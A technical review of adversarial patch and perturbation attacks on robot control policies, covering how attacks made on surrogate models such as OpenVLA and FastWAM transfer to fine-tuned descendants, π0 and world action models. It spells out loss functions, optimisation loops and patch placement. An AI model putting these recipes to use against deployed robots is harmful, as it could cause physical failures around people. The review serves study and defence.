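An attack made on A changes all four inputs in the same direction. When applied to B, it has an effect of 3.9ε, which is 91% of the maximum possible effect of 4.3ε. An attack made on B changes the last two inputs in the opposite direction from the first two, so its effects cancel out when it is applied to A. In this example, A is the better surrogate because it spreads its weight evenly, so its perturbation also covers the one input that B relies on.

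Diffusion Policy might be a good surrogate for a similar reason if it relies on more of the image than the other methods do. Its training may encourage this, since the network has to estimate the noise in whole action sequences at many noise levels. Nobody has shown that it works this way. Comparing which parts of the image produce the largest gradients in each policy would be a first step toward testing it.

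Kalra and colleagues conclude that grey-box transfer is generally the strongest form of transfer, but their results include exceptions. On the Can task, a perturbation made on Diffusion Policy reduced LSTM-GMM's success rate to 0.11, while one made on another LSTM-GMM policy left it at 0.48. On Square, the Diffusion Policy perturbation reduced plain cloning's success rate to 0.04, and one made on another plain cloning policy reduced it to 0.07, though this difference could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues built their Atari attack around identifying the target's learning algorithm, but against LSTM-GMM on Can, an attacker would have done better by making the perturbation on a policy trained by a different method.

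### Does a harder task make transfer easier?

Kalra and colleagues conclude that behaviour-cloned policies become easier to attack as the task gets harder, and that this also holds for transferred attacks. This is reasonable to expect, because putting a nut over a rod takes much more precision than lifting a cube, so the same error in the arm's movements is more likely to cause failure.

In the earlier version, three policies also succeeded less often on Square than on Can under random noise. LSTM-GMM succeeded 94% of the time on Can and 36% on Square, VQ-BeT 96% and 64%, and plain cloning 62% and 42%. Random noise doesn't use a surrogate, so some of the extra damage on Square must have another cause.

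We can separate the two effects by averaging the earlier version's results over the 12 pairs of different methods that don't involve implicit cloning.

| | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Average success under random noise | 88% | 60% |
| Average success under transferred perturbations | 49% | 39% |
| Difference | 39 points | 21 points |

The average success rate under transferred perturbations was lower on Square than on Can, but it was closer to the rate under noise. This is partly because noise had already reduced success on Square, leaving less for an attack to remove. But even as a proportion of success under noise, the fall was larger on Can (44%) than on Square (34%). Most of the difference comes from Diffusion Policy, which transferred perturbations harmed on Can but barely affected on Square.

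So a harder task makes failure under attack more likely, but these results don't show that it makes weaknesses more widely shared. Measuring how far each perturbation moved the arm's actions would help distinguish these two effects, because that measurement wouldn't depend on how much error the task allows.

Implicit cloning almost never completed the Can or Square tasks even without an attack, so its near-zero success rates under transferred perturbations are not evidence that the attacks transferred. On Can, for example, its unattacked success rate in the earlier version was 9%. It is a usable target on Lift, where it succeeded 95% of the time without an attack.

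The Push-T task, which appears in the earlier version, avoids this problem. In it, a round tool pushes a T-shaped block into position on a flat surface. Implicit cloning scored 0.74 without an attack, 0.47 under the perturbation made on VQ-BeT and 0.24 under the one made on Diffusion Policy. Diffusion Policy was again a good surrogate, as the perturbation made on it reduced the other methods' scores to between 0.10 and 0.27. It was also more vulnerable as a target than on Square, with its score falling from 0.88 to 0.61 under the perturbation made on VQ-BeT.

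### The shared image encoder

All five policies extract features from camera images with the same type of encoder, ResNet-18, an 18-layer image-recognition network. They differ mainly in how they use those features to calculate actions, so a perturbation that disrupts the encoder could harm all five. The cross-game Atari results have a similar problem, because every agent used a similar network and the same emulator.

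Kalra and colleagues tested the encoder's influence by applying perturbations made on ResNet-18 policies to policies trained with the same learning method but a larger encoder, ResNet-50. The table shows the ResNet-50 policies' scores before and after the attack, from the earlier version.

| Method | Lift | Can | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 1.00 → 0.75 | 0.70 → 0.34 | 0.62 → 0.20 |
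| LSTM-GMM | 1.00 → 0.25 | 0.25 → 0.00 | 0.56 → 0.21 |
| Implicit cloning | 0.50 → 0.38 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.57 → 0.27 |
| Diffusion Policy | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.88 → 0.30 | 0.78 → 0.54 |
| VQ-BeT | 1.00 → 0.98 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.65 → 0.29 |

Attacks can still work after a change of encoder, at least between two encoders of the same family. The most convincing case is Diffusion Policy on the Can task, where the attack lowered the score by 58 points and random noise did no harm to the ResNet-18 version. The effect is inconsistent, however. The attack had no effect on VQ-BeT on Can but more than halved its score on Push-T.

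The ResNet-50 comparison has no random control of its own, so some of the other falls in score are hard to interpret. For example, LSTM-GMM's score on Lift fell to 0.25, but the ordinary LSTM-GMM policy was very sensitive to noise on that task. The two encoders also have similar designs, so the test doesn't show what would happen if the target used a completely different kind of image encoder.

Kalra and colleagues also applied perturbations made on Lift to policies trained with the same method for other tasks. On Can, the success rate fell by 40% for LSTM-GMM and 45% for Diffusion Policy, but VQ-BeT was unaffected. Random noise of the same size hardly affected any of the three on Can, so the two falls are good evidence of transfer between tasks. On Square, the success rate fell by 38.9% for LSTM-GMM, 6.6% for Diffusion Policy and 11.4% for VQ-BeT. The LSTM-GMM result on Square is weak evidence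 of transfer, because random noise left that policy succeeding only 36% of the time and might explain the whole fall.

Shared encoder weaknesses could explain transfer between methods and between tasks, and the policies' training images may also share features. But a shared encoder type can't explain why transfer differs so much between the two directions on Square, or why a retrained VQ-BeT policy was not harmed on Lift. In the earlier version, Kalra and colleagues suggest that Diffusion Policy and implicit cloning resist attacks because they choose actions partly at random, and that VQ-BeT is vulnerable because it has to choose between separate codes. They don't test either idea, and they leave the relationship between visual features and actions to future work.

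Training each method with several unrelated encoders would show how much of the transfer depends on the encoder. Training the surrogate and target on separate sets of demonstrations would show how much depends on shared data. This second experiment would also be closer to a real attack, since an outsider is unlikely to have the demonstrations used to train the robot.

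## Robot foundation models of the same family and of another

The policies that Kalra and colleagues attacked shared a type of image encoder, but many newer robot policies also share trained weights. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's actions. Developers usually start with a vision-language model that has learnt from images and text from the internet, then train it further on robot demonstrations. Other teams can then fine-tune the VLA, training it a little more on their own robot and tasks. Policies built from the same pretrained model form a family. If that model is public, an attacker can download it and use it as a surrogate for the policies built from it.

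### From camera image to arm movement

OpenVLA, an open-source VLA with about seven billion weights, is the surrogate in most of these experiments. Its developers started from a public vision-language model called Prismatic and trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations, as *OpenVLA* (2024) explains. It turns an image into a movement in four stages:

1. The vision encoder describes the image in numbers, called features. OpenVLA uses two pretrained image networks, SigLIP and DINOv2, which each produce features for 256 small squares of the image.
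2. The projector, a small network, converts each square's features into a token, the format in which a language model takes in words.
3. The language model, Llama 2, processes the image tokens together with the instruction.
4. The action head turns the language model's output into seven numbers. Three move the robot's hand, three rotate it and one opens or closes the gripper.

OpenVLA produces actions much as a language model produces words. It divides the range of each of an action's seven numbers into 256 bins, and, according to *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025), the bins replace the 256 tokens that Llama 2 used least.

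Fine-tuning can change parts of this pipeline and keep the rest. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) introduced OpenVLA-OFT, a descendant of OpenVLA that can take images from several cameras and readings of the robot's own position, but still passes the images through SigLIP and DINOv2.

π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, belongs to another family. It has no action bins. Instead it generates a sequence of movements by flow matching, which resembles the step-by-step denoising in Diffusion Policy.

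### Why a public ancestor helps the attacker

*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) describes an attacker who optimises an adversarial patch on a public VLA with public data. The attacker then uses the patch against a private model derived from that VLA, without seeing the private model's weights or training data.

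This attacker has an advantage over the grey-box attackers who trained their own Atari agents. Those agents and their targets started from different random weights, whereas a base model and its descendant start from the same ones. Suppose a linear policy has normally distributed weights, and fine-tuning adds to each an independent random change about half the size of a typical weight. An attack made on the original policy then has 89% of the effect on the fine-tuned policy that an attack made directly on it would have. In the earlier example, where two policies had matching signs on 55% of their weights, the transferred attack kept only 10% of the effect.

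How closely real descendants follow this example depends on how much fine-tuning changes the weights that process images and on whether the attacker targets a part of the model that the descendant has kept.

### Patches aimed at OpenVLA's action bins

*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced the attacks that later work uses as baselines. Each attack optimises a patch through the full model, from pixels to action bins.

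| Attack | What the patch should do |
|---|---|
| UMA | Make the correct bins less likely |
| UADA | Push the chosen numbers to whichever end of their range is farther from the correct value |
| UPA | Send the hand in a different direction |
| TMA | Produce a value that the attacker has chosen |

UMA adapts an attack on image classifiers. Neighbouring bins differ by only about 0.007, so changing the predicted bin may hardly change the movement. UADA avoids this weakness by shifting the average of the bins' values, weighted by their probabilities. If the correct value is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, UADA pushes the average towards 1.

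Wang and colleagues report increases in failure rate of up to 100% in simulation and 43% in physical tests. But they made their patches with full access to the target model, and the attacks depend on how OpenVLA encodes actions as discrete bins. An attacker can't compute them on π0, which doesn't use bins.

### Patches aimed at the image features

In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe UPA-RFAS, a patch attack designed to transfer between models. It tries to change the features produced by the vision encoder and projector. Models descended from OpenVLA are more likely to have kept these components than its action head. The patch covers 50 by 50 pixels of a 224-by-224 image, or about 5%.

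Write f(x) for the features of a clean image x, and x′ for the same image with the patch. The feature objective has two terms, and the attacker maximises both. One is the total absolute change in the features:

L₁ = ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖₁.

The other is a contrastive loss, which measures how hard it is to match a clean image to its own patched version among a batch of patched images:

L_con = −log [exp(s(xᵢ, x′ᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(xᵢ, x′ⱼ)/τ)], averaged over the images i.

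Here s is the cosine similarity between two images' features, which depends on their directions and not their lengths, and τ is 0.07. Suppose a batch holds two images, and a clean image has a similarity of 0.9 to its own patched version and 0.8 to the other image's patched version. The fraction is then 0.81 and the loss is 0.21. If the patch lowers the first similarity to 0.7, the fraction drops to 0.19 and the loss rises to 1.64.

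Lu and colleagues optimise the patch with two nested loops:

1. Take two training images and place the patch at a random position and angle.
2. In the inner loop, spend eight steps finding an invisible perturbation, of at most 2/255 per value, that reduces the patch's effect on the features.
3. In the outer loop, keep that perturbation in place and spend 50 steps changing the patch to increase its effect, with a new position and angle at each step.
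4. Repeat with other images, for 2,000 rounds in total.

The inner loop is a substitute for adversarial training. Earlier work on image classifiers found that attacks transfer better from surrogates trained to resist perturbations, but training a large VLA this way would take a great deal of compute. Lu and colleagues therefore use the inner loop to make each image harder to attack, without changing the model's weights.

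The outer loop also includes two losses specific to VLAs. One, the attention loss, targets the language model's attention, which is how much each word of the instruction draws on each image token. The attacker tries to increase the patch's share of attention by at least 10 percentage points more than that of any other part of the image. For example, the patch meets this margin if a word's attention to the patch area rises from 10% to 40% and its attention to every other square rises by at most 5 points.

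The semantic loss moves the patch's features towards those of phrases such as "pick up" and "left", and away from those of the current instruction. The patch should then suggest an action that doesn't fit the robot's task.

### Which parts of the attack matter?

To find out, Lu and colleagues removed one part at a time. They made these patches on OpenVLA-7B, the general model trained on real-world data, and tested them on four OpenVLA-OFT policies, each fine-tuned on one suite of LIBERO. LIBERO is a simulated benchmark with four suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long) of ten tasks each.

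| Version of the attack | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 61.5% |
| Without the inner loop | 62.25% |
| Without the attention loss | 62.5% |
| Without the semantic loss | 63.5% |
| Without the absolute-change term | 64.0% |
| Without the contrastive term | 70.75% |
| Without the whole feature objective | 85.75% |

The feature objective accounts for nearly all of the attack's effect. Without it, the attack is no better than the older ones, the best of which left a success rate of 84.5% in the same test. Each average covers 400 attempts, so differences of less than about 7 points could easily be chance. The effects of the inner loop and of both VLA-specific losses are that small, although Lu and colleagues present all three as contributing to transfer.

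The results for the semantic loss are another reason for caution. Using only action phrases raised the success rate to 71.25%, and using only direction phrases raised it to 75%, both worse for the attacker than omitting the loss. Either badly chosen phrases weaken the attack, or results vary widely between optimisation runs.

### From OpenVLA to its descendants and to π0

The next table gives average success rates for three kinds of target. "Simulated" surrogates are OpenVLA models fine-tuned on LIBERO-Long, and "real-data" surrogates are OpenVLA-7B models trained with real-world recordings. The older attacks are versions of UMA, UADA and TMA, and each entry for them gives the result of the most damaging one.

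| Target | No attack | Best older attack, simulated surrogate | UPA-RFAS, simulated surrogate | Best older attack, real-data surrogate | UPA-RFAS, real-data surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, fine-tuned on all four suites together | 98.25% | 41.25% | 5.75% | 65.0% | 40.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, fine-tuned on each suite separately | 97.0% | 60.75% | 43.5% | 84.5% | 61.5% |
| π0 | 92.0% | 88.5% | 86.0% | 89.0% | 83.5% |

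UPA-RFAS nearly disabled the jointly fine-tuned descendant but lowered π0's success rate by only 6 points. White-box results predicted transfer poorly. In Lu and colleagues' white-box test, UADA aimed at all three position numbers cut success to zero on every suite, but the jointly fine-tuned descendant still had a 41.25% success rate under the same attack.

Lu and colleagues label the real-data columns "physical", but the word refers only to the data behind the surrogate. The targets still performed LIBERO tasks in simulation, and their success rates without an attack are the same in both settings. Lu and colleagues suggest that physical transfer is harder partly because real robots move more smoothly, but that can't explain results from a simulated robot.

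The transfer tests did not include a random patch, but the weaker attacks serve as a rough control because they used the same kind of patch on the same tasks. With one TMA patch made on the real-data surrogate, the jointly fine-tuned target still succeeded 91.25% of the time. A coloured square therefore doesn't necessarily do much damage, and most of the fall to 40.25% under UPA-RFAS must come from that patch's design. On π0, the falls of 6 and 8.5 points are probably larger than chance would produce, but the 2.5-point lead over the best older attack on the simulated surrogate is not.

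Success rates for separately fine-tuned targets also differed greatly between suites, which the average doesn't show. With the simulated surrogate, UPA-RFAS reduced success to 3% on Long, the suite on which the surrogate had been fine-tuned, but only to an average of 57% on the other three. Four of the six older attacks also reduced success on Long to 3% or 4%. Attacks seem to transfer much better when the surrogate and target share a task as well as an ancestor.

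Lu and colleagues tested the attack on a real robot in only nine attempts, three at each of three tasks, and the robot failed all nine. With so few attempts, the robot's true success rate under attack could still be as high as about 28%. The test also had no random control.

Making a descendant fail is also easier than making it do something specific. *TRAP* (2026) tests patches that hijack the reasoning steps some VLAs generate before they act. Even within a family, these targeted attacks can lose well over half their success when transferred. An attack made on one version of MolmoAct succeeded 48.05% of the time on that version and 18.39% on a version with different fine-tuning. For InstructVLA, the rate fell from 33.10% to 9.20% when the target also took the robot's state as input.

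### Does a linear map between features explain transfer?

Lu and colleagues offer a mathematical account of why a change in the surrogate's features should also change the target's. They assume that one model's features are nearly a linear function of the other's:

f_T(x) = f_S(x)A + e(x).

Here f_S and f_T are the surrogate's and target's features, A is a fixed matrix, and e(x) is whatever the matrix fails to capture. Suppose the patch changes the surrogate's features by Δ_S, and changes e by no more than r. The target's features then change by Δ_SA plus a term no longer than r, which gives

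‖Δ_T‖ ≥ σ_min‖Δ_S‖ − r.

The number σ_min is the smallest singular value of A, the factor by which A scales the direction it shrinks most. The inequality is correct, but it guarantees damage only if σ_min‖Δ_S‖ is larger than r.

Suppose A leaves the first of two features unchanged and multiplies the second by 0.01, and r is 0.5. A patch that moves the surrogate's first feature by 10 must change the target's features by at least 9.5. A patch that moves the second feature by 10 contributes only 0.1, which the error term can cancel. The general bound has to cover both patches, so it uses the smaller factor, 0.01, and guarantees nothing for either.

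The evidence concerns the well-preserved directions, like the first feature in this example. Lu and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the directions in two feature spaces that vary together most closely. They found correlations close to 1 for the top directions but don't report σ_min. Correlation also ignores size, so a feature could be a hundred times smaller in the target and still have a correlation of 1.

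They also fitted a linear map from one model's features to the other's, with an R² of about 0.65. The map therefore misses about 35% of the variation in the target's features, so r may be large. If they fitted it on ordinary images, it may fit patched ones even worse, because the attacker chooses the patch to produce unusual features.

The guarantee is weaker still for the total absolute change, which UPA-RFAS maximises. Lu and colleagues' version of the guarantee for this quantity divides σ_min by √d, where d is the number of features. *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (2026) gives the output of OpenVLA's projector as 4,096 numbers for each of 256 image tokens, so √d is 64 even for a single token.

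A narrower and more plausible claim is that UPA-RFAS transfers when it moves features along directions the two models share. The ablation fits this claim, since the term that controls the size of the change mattered less than the contrastive term, which Lu and colleagues say controls its direction. They could test the claim by measuring how far each patch moves the features of OpenVLA-OFT and π0. They don't say which pair of models gave the R² of 0.65, so we can't tell whether the linear fit is worse for π0, as we would expect from their account.

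Even then, a large change in features might not make the robot fail, because the language model may barely use the affected features.

### A patch that resembles the robot's arm

Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observe in *VLA-Hijack* that a patch optimised only to cause wrong actions often comes to resemble part of a robot arm. They argue that this is because a VLA, however it represents actions, has to find the robot's arm in the image before it can plan a movement.

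Their attack has two aims. The patch should change the image features most where the encoder's attention is highest, which tends to be around the arm, and the patch's own features should resemble those of an arm. For the second aim, the attacker switches every five steps between matching the patch's features to those of words such as "robot" and "claw" and matching them to the average features of the real arm.

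A patch made using the OpenVLA policy for LIBERO-Spatial was tested on 11 other policies, each fine-tuned for one suite. The average success rates in this table are calculated from the reported failure rates.

| Patch | Other OpenVLA policies (3) | UniVLA policies (4) | CronusVLA policies (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 95% | 92% |
| Random noise | 66% | 93% | 90% |
| Picture of a robot arm | 55% | 90% | 90% |
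| UADA, three position numbers | 4% | 82% | 87% |
| VLA-Hijack | 0% | 26% | 79% |

UniVLA's success rate fell from 93% under noise to 26% under the attack, which is strong evidence of transfer to a policy with a different action representation. UniVLA plans in learnt action codes instead of OpenVLA's bins. The effect varied greatly between suites: success was 0% on Object and about 75% on Goal. The attack lowered the success rate of CronusVLA, which uses several frames and outputs continuous actions, by only 11 points more than noise did.

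Fu and colleagues report an average failure rate of 61.64% across the 11 targets, but that figure includes three OpenVLA policies that failed almost every time. For the eight UniVLA and CronusVLA policies alone, the average is about 47%, compared with 8% under random noise.

Transfer also worked in the other direction. A patch made on UniVLA's Object policy reduced the average success of the four OpenVLA policies to about 4%. It also caused more failures on UniVLA's Goal policy (78.0%) than a patch made on that policy itself (63.8%). A white-box attack that optimises features instead of failures therefore does not always give the worst case.

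The attack's success hardly depended on whether the surrogate's images came from simulation or the real world. Patches made with real-world images on OpenVLA-7B produced an average failure rate of 63.68% across all 12 policies.

UADA lost most of its effect in that test and left the four OpenVLA policies with an average success rate of 64%. Lu and colleagues also made UADA patches on OpenVLA-7B with real-world data, but those patches reduced OpenVLA's success on LIBERO to zero. Differences in where the teams placed the patches or how long they optimised them might explain this. Until someone reconciles the two results, we should be careful with claims about how far a new attack outperforms UADA.

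The two teams also disagree about what transfers. Lu and colleagues regard a patch that resembles a gripper as overfitted to the surrogate, while Fu and colleagues treat the resemblance as the reason their attack succeeded. Wang, Xu and Li examined both attacks and found that UPA-RFAS, too, creates arm-like features at the patch. They also optimised UADA patches on OpenVLA while constraining them to preserve the features of the real arm. When the constraint was strong enough, the attack did little more damage than a noise patch. This is evidence that the arm matters, at least in OpenVLA, but it isn't conclusive, because preserving those features also limits how much the patch can change the rest of the image's features.

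### Patches made without any robot policy

Although OpenVLA and UniVLA use different action formats, both descend from Prismatic, as *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (Pang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out. VLA-Hijack's success on UniVLA is therefore transfer between distantly related models.

Pang and colleagues asked whether an attacker could work from a VLA's ancestor alone. The ancestor is Prismatic for OpenVLA and UniVLA, and PaliGemma for π0.5, a successor to π0. The team optimised patches on these vision-language models to change the image tokens that leave the projector and to remove evidence of the instruction's objects, attributes and relations from the language model's middle layers. They compared the results with patches of random noise and plain grey squares.

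| Patch | OpenVLA | UniVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 93.1% | 96.6% |
| Plain grey | 48.2% | 74.4% | 94.4% |
| Random noise | 49.0% | 67.6% | 94.6% |
| Made on the ancestor | 33.2% | 46.0% | 93.6% |

OpenVLA lost 36 points under the attack and 20 under random noise alone, so the optimisation accounts for 16 points. For UniVLA, it accounts for 22 of the 47 points lost. Noise did far more harm here than in Fu and colleagues' tests, perhaps because Pang and colleagues put the patch at a random position, where it can cover an object.

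The choice of surrogate made a clear difference. Patches made on LLaVA, which shares OpenVLA's language model but not its vision encoder, left OpenVLA with a success rate of 43.8%. Patches made on PaliGemma left it at 48.7%, almost the same as with noise. Pang and colleagues conclude that a shared language model is not enough for strong transfer. The PaliGemma result suggests that a similar encoder is not enough either, since PaliGemma's encoder is based on SigLIP, one of the two networks in OpenVLA's encoder. With only three surrogates, it is hard to say which shared part matters most.

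The attacker doesn't seem to need images from the target's setting. Patches made on Prismatic with real-world robot images left OpenVLA with a success rate of 32.9%, compared with 33.2% for patches made with LIBERO images.

Pang and colleagues also measured how much the patch changed OpenVLA's actions on the Spatial suite, reporting similarity as e⁻ᵈ, where d is the average distance between the actions with and without the patch. Similarity was 0.48 under the attack and 0.52 under random noise, so the attack moved the actions only about 12% farther than noise did. Yet the success rate was 39.0% under the attack and 66.2% under noise. The attack may have pushed the arm in a more consistent direction, or caused its largest errors at critical moments.

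### Is π0 hard to reach or just hard to harm?

The small losses on π0 and π0.5 could mean that attacks don't transfer between families, or that these policies resist patches from any source. Wang, Xu and Li appear to have optimised patches on π0 itself, so their results help to distinguish the two explanations. They used images from the Spatial suite and tested the patches on all four suites. The table shows their success rates and those for EDPA, a feature attack from *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025).

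| Attack | OpenVLA, Spatial | OpenVLA, average of other suites | π0, Spatial | π0, average of other suites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 65% | 95% | 91% |
| UPA-RFAS | 0% | 0% | 53% | 84% |
| EDPA | 0% | 0% | 72% | 85% |
| VLA-Hijack | 0% | 3% | 12% | 24% |
| Extra robot arm in the image | 6% | 3% | 59% | 41% |

Outside the Spatial suite, UPA-RFAS patches made on π0 did little more damage to π0 than the ones Lu and colleagues had made on OpenVLA. Much of π0's resistance in their experiment may therefore have had nothing to do with its being from a different family than OpenVLA. But the difference in family probably mattered too. On Spatial, π0's success rate was 53% under the patch made on π0 and more than 80% under Lu and colleagues' patches. Part of that gap could come from the fact that the patch made on π0 was made with Spatial images and theirs were not.

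π0 is not immune to patches. VLA-Hijack did severe damage on all four suites when its patch was made on π0, and simply adding a second robot arm to the image cut the average success rate from 92% to 45%. The second arm needs no surrogate at all, so an attacker who can't get hold of a related model may still have an option. An unrelated object of the same size would be a useful control, because the extra arm might also hide things the robot needs to see.

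Pang and colleagues suggest two reasons for π0.5's resistance. Its training changed many of PaliGemma's weights, which would make PaliGemma a worse surrogate for it, and flow matching may smooth out disturbances before they reach the robot. They didn't test the two separately. Flow matching can't be a complete defence if VLA-Hijack defeats π0, which also uses it. Diffusion Policy also refines its actions in steps, and this didn't protect it from Kalra and colleagues' white-box attacks.

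A policy's ancestor is not always the best surrogate. The most damaging patches that Pang and colleagues tried on π0.5 were UADA patches made on OpenVLA, which belongs to a different family. They reduced π0.5's success rate to 87.7% when made with LIBERO images and to 82.9% when made with real-world images. No patch made on PaliGemma, the ancestor of π0.5, reduced it below 92%. PaliGemma has never controlled a robot, so a VLA from another family may share weaknesses with π0.5 that PaliGemma lacks, such as a reliance on locating the arm.

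No published study has yet used the same attack to make patches against π0, a close relative of π0 and OpenVLA, then tested them all on one π0 target, with the patch in the same place and a random patch as a control. Such a comparison would show how much protection a different family gives. For now, an operator who fine-tunes a public VLA should expect attacks on the base model to carry over, but can't assume that switching to another family will stop them.

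## One patch tested on five robot policies

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, made a patch using a policy called FastWAM and used it unchanged on four policies they hadn't inspected. One was π0, which patches made using OpenVLA had barely affected. π0 succeeded in 93% of attempts without a patch and in 24.25% with this one. But a patch of random colours in the same place also lowered π0's success rate, to 76.25%, so we need to separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of putting any patch there.

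### World action models

FastWAM is a world action model, a robot policy that uses predictions of how the scene will change when it generates actions. *WAM-Cache* (2026) describes a common design. An encoder compresses the camera images into a smaller grid of numbers, which a video network processes. A second network, the action expert, generates actions by removing noise in steps, as Diffusion Policy does, using the video network's features at each step.

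World action models differ in how much they predict while the robot is working. FastWAM generates no future video, as Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *PASA-KV*. Its action expert reads features computed from the current images. Cosmos Policy generates future states and actions together. Liu and colleagues targeted two world action models, Cosmos Policy and LaWAM, and two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.

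### How the patch is made

The patch is a 25 cm square, about as wide as a dinner plate, made of 50 by 50 coloured cells. Liu and colleagues optimise it on the ten tasks of LIBERO-Long:

1. For each task, place the patch on the surface beneath the first movable object that the instruction mentions. If the robot has to put soup and tomato sauce in a basket, the patch goes under the soup.
2. Pick a moment from a recorded demonstration of each task. Rotate the patch by a random angle and vary its brightness and contrast.
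3. Calculate how the patch would look to a fixed camera and to the camera on the robot's wrist. A pixel shows the patch only if nothing else is closer to the camera at that point, so the object and the arm can hide parts of it.
4. Run FastWAM on the images with and without the patch, keeping the instruction, the robot's position readings and the starting noise the same. Record the action expert's 32 hidden tokens, the last vectors it computes before a final readout turns them into actions.
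5. Adjust the patch's colours to increase the distance between the two sets of tokens, averaged over the ten tasks.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for 8,000 updates.

The team made two patches, each with a different measure of distance. If h holds all the token values without the patch and h′ holds the values with it, the measures are

D_R = ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖ and D_C = 1 − cos φ,

where φ is the angle between h and h′. Suppose a patch doubles every value. D_R is then 1, but D_C is 0 because the direction hasn't changed. If a patch instead turns h by 90 degrees and leaves its length alone, D_R is 1.41 and D_C is 1. Liu and colleagues call the resulting patches RMS and cosine.

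Neither measure requires the attacker to choose a wrong action in advance, so one patch can work on tasks that need different movements. Attacking the last tokens also leaves little later processing that could keep the change from affecting the output. Wu and colleagues found that this can happen in attacks on earlier features. When they attacked FastWAM's 30 video layers one at a time, how far a patch moved a layer's features was only loosely related to the damage it did, with rank correlations of 0.32 and 0.53 for the two kinds of feature they measured.

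However, the targets don't contain FastWAM's tokens, so the patch can transfer only if the pattern that moves those tokens also disturbs other policies. The attacker can't determine from the method whether it will.

### Success rates on all five policies

In the tests, the simulator drew the patch as a flat, stationary object in the scene. Each success rate in this table comes from 400 attempts, 100 in each of LIBERO's four suites.

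| Policy | No patch | Random patch | RMS patch | Cosine patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (surrogate) | 95.5% | 62.25% | 35.25% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.25% | 41.75% | 36.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 41.25% | 38.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.5% | 49.25% | 50.0% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.25% | 24.25% | 26.0% |

The gaps between the two optimised patches are small enough to be due to chance. Both severely damaged all four policies that the attacker hadn't inspected.

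π0 ended up with a lower success rate than FastWAM, the policy on which Liu and colleagues made the patches. Resemblance to the surrogate can't explain this, since no policy resembles FastWAM more than FastWAM itself. The target's own fragility must matter too. Of the four uninspected policies, π0 had the lowest success rate under every patch in the study, including the random one.

The random patch harmed FastWAM more than π0, but the optimised patches left π0 worse off than FastWAM, so sensitivity to random patches doesn't fully measure a policy's fragility. π0 may be especially sensitive to something in the optimised pattern. FastWAM and π0 both generate actions by removing noise in steps, which might give them a common weakness, but Cosmos Policy does this too and withstood the patches better than π0.

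The division between world action models and VLAs doesn't predict the results either. The two uninspected world action models fell between the two VLAs.

Success also varied greatly between suites. This table averages the results for the four uninspected policies.

| Suite | No patch | Random patch | RMS patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 92.3% | 66.3% | 11.8% |
| Object | 99.5% | 95.8% | 21.0% |
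| Goal | 97.5% | 88.8% | 58.0% |
| Spatial | 97.5% | 91.3% | 65.8% |

The patch was most effective on Long, the suite used to optimise it, but it did nearly as well on Object, which Liu and colleagues had held out. Familiar tasks therefore can't fully explain why its effectiveness differed between suites. Dai, Dai and colleagues (2026) note in *UniTexture* that every scene in Goal and Spatial contains the same bowl and plate. A wide bowl may hide more of a patch beneath it than a tin of soup does, though nobody has tested whether this explains the difference.

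### How much of the damage comes from the pattern?

The random patch lowered FastWAM's success rate by 33 points, and the better of the two optimised patches lowered it by a further 30. More than half of the total damage to this surrogate therefore came from having any patch under the object. In the Spatial suite, FastWAM succeeded in 55 of 100 attempts with the random patch and 58 with the RMS patch, so optimisation added no measurable damage there.

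The uninspected policies, by contrast, lost 7 to 17 points with the random patch and another 38 to 52 with the RMS patch. The optimised pattern therefore caused about three quarters or more of the damage to each. Relative to the random control, the attack was more effective on every one of them than on the policy used to make it.

The random patch may understate the harm that an unoptimised patch can do. If a camera records the patch at low resolution, neighbouring random colours blend towards grey, while an optimised patch may have larger areas of strong colour. Shuffling blocks of the optimised patch would give a control with similar colours and contrast.

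### The same patch in other places

Liu and colleagues also put the optimised patches at three fixed points on the table, chosen without regard to the objects. The next table shows the results for the RMS patch, with the range across the three points in the middle column.

| Policy | Random patch under the object | RMS patch elsewhere on the table | RMS patch under the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 62.25% | 76–85.25% | 35.25% |
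| LaWAM | 92.25% | 80.25–91.25% | 41.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 86.0% | 76.75–88% | 41.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 87.5% | 75.25–86.25% | 49.25% |
| π0 | 76.25% | 50–77% | 24.25% |

The patch did most of its damage only when it was both optimised and placed under the object. LaWAM, for example, lost 7 points with a random patch under the object, an average of 14 with the optimised patch elsewhere, and 57 with the optimised patch under the object. In all five policies, the combination caused a larger loss than the two separate losses added together. A likely reason is that the robot has to look closely at the object to grasp it, and the wrist camera sees more of the patch as the hand approaches.

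No random patch was tested at the other three points, so we can't tell how much the optimised pattern contributed there. π0's success rate fell to 50% with the optimised patch in the centre of the table, but a random patch in the robot's working area might also have lowered it considerably.

The comparison also favours the position under the object because Liu and colleagues optimised the patch for that position. A patch optimised for the centre of the table might work much better there. The test shows where this patch works best, which may not be where a robot is most vulnerable.

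In a second experiment, the team moved the patch from under the first object to under the second. Six tasks in LIBERO-Long have two movable target objects, and each policy attempted each of these tasks ten times. The five policies succeeded in 10 of 300 attempts with the RMS patch and in 7 with the cosine patch.

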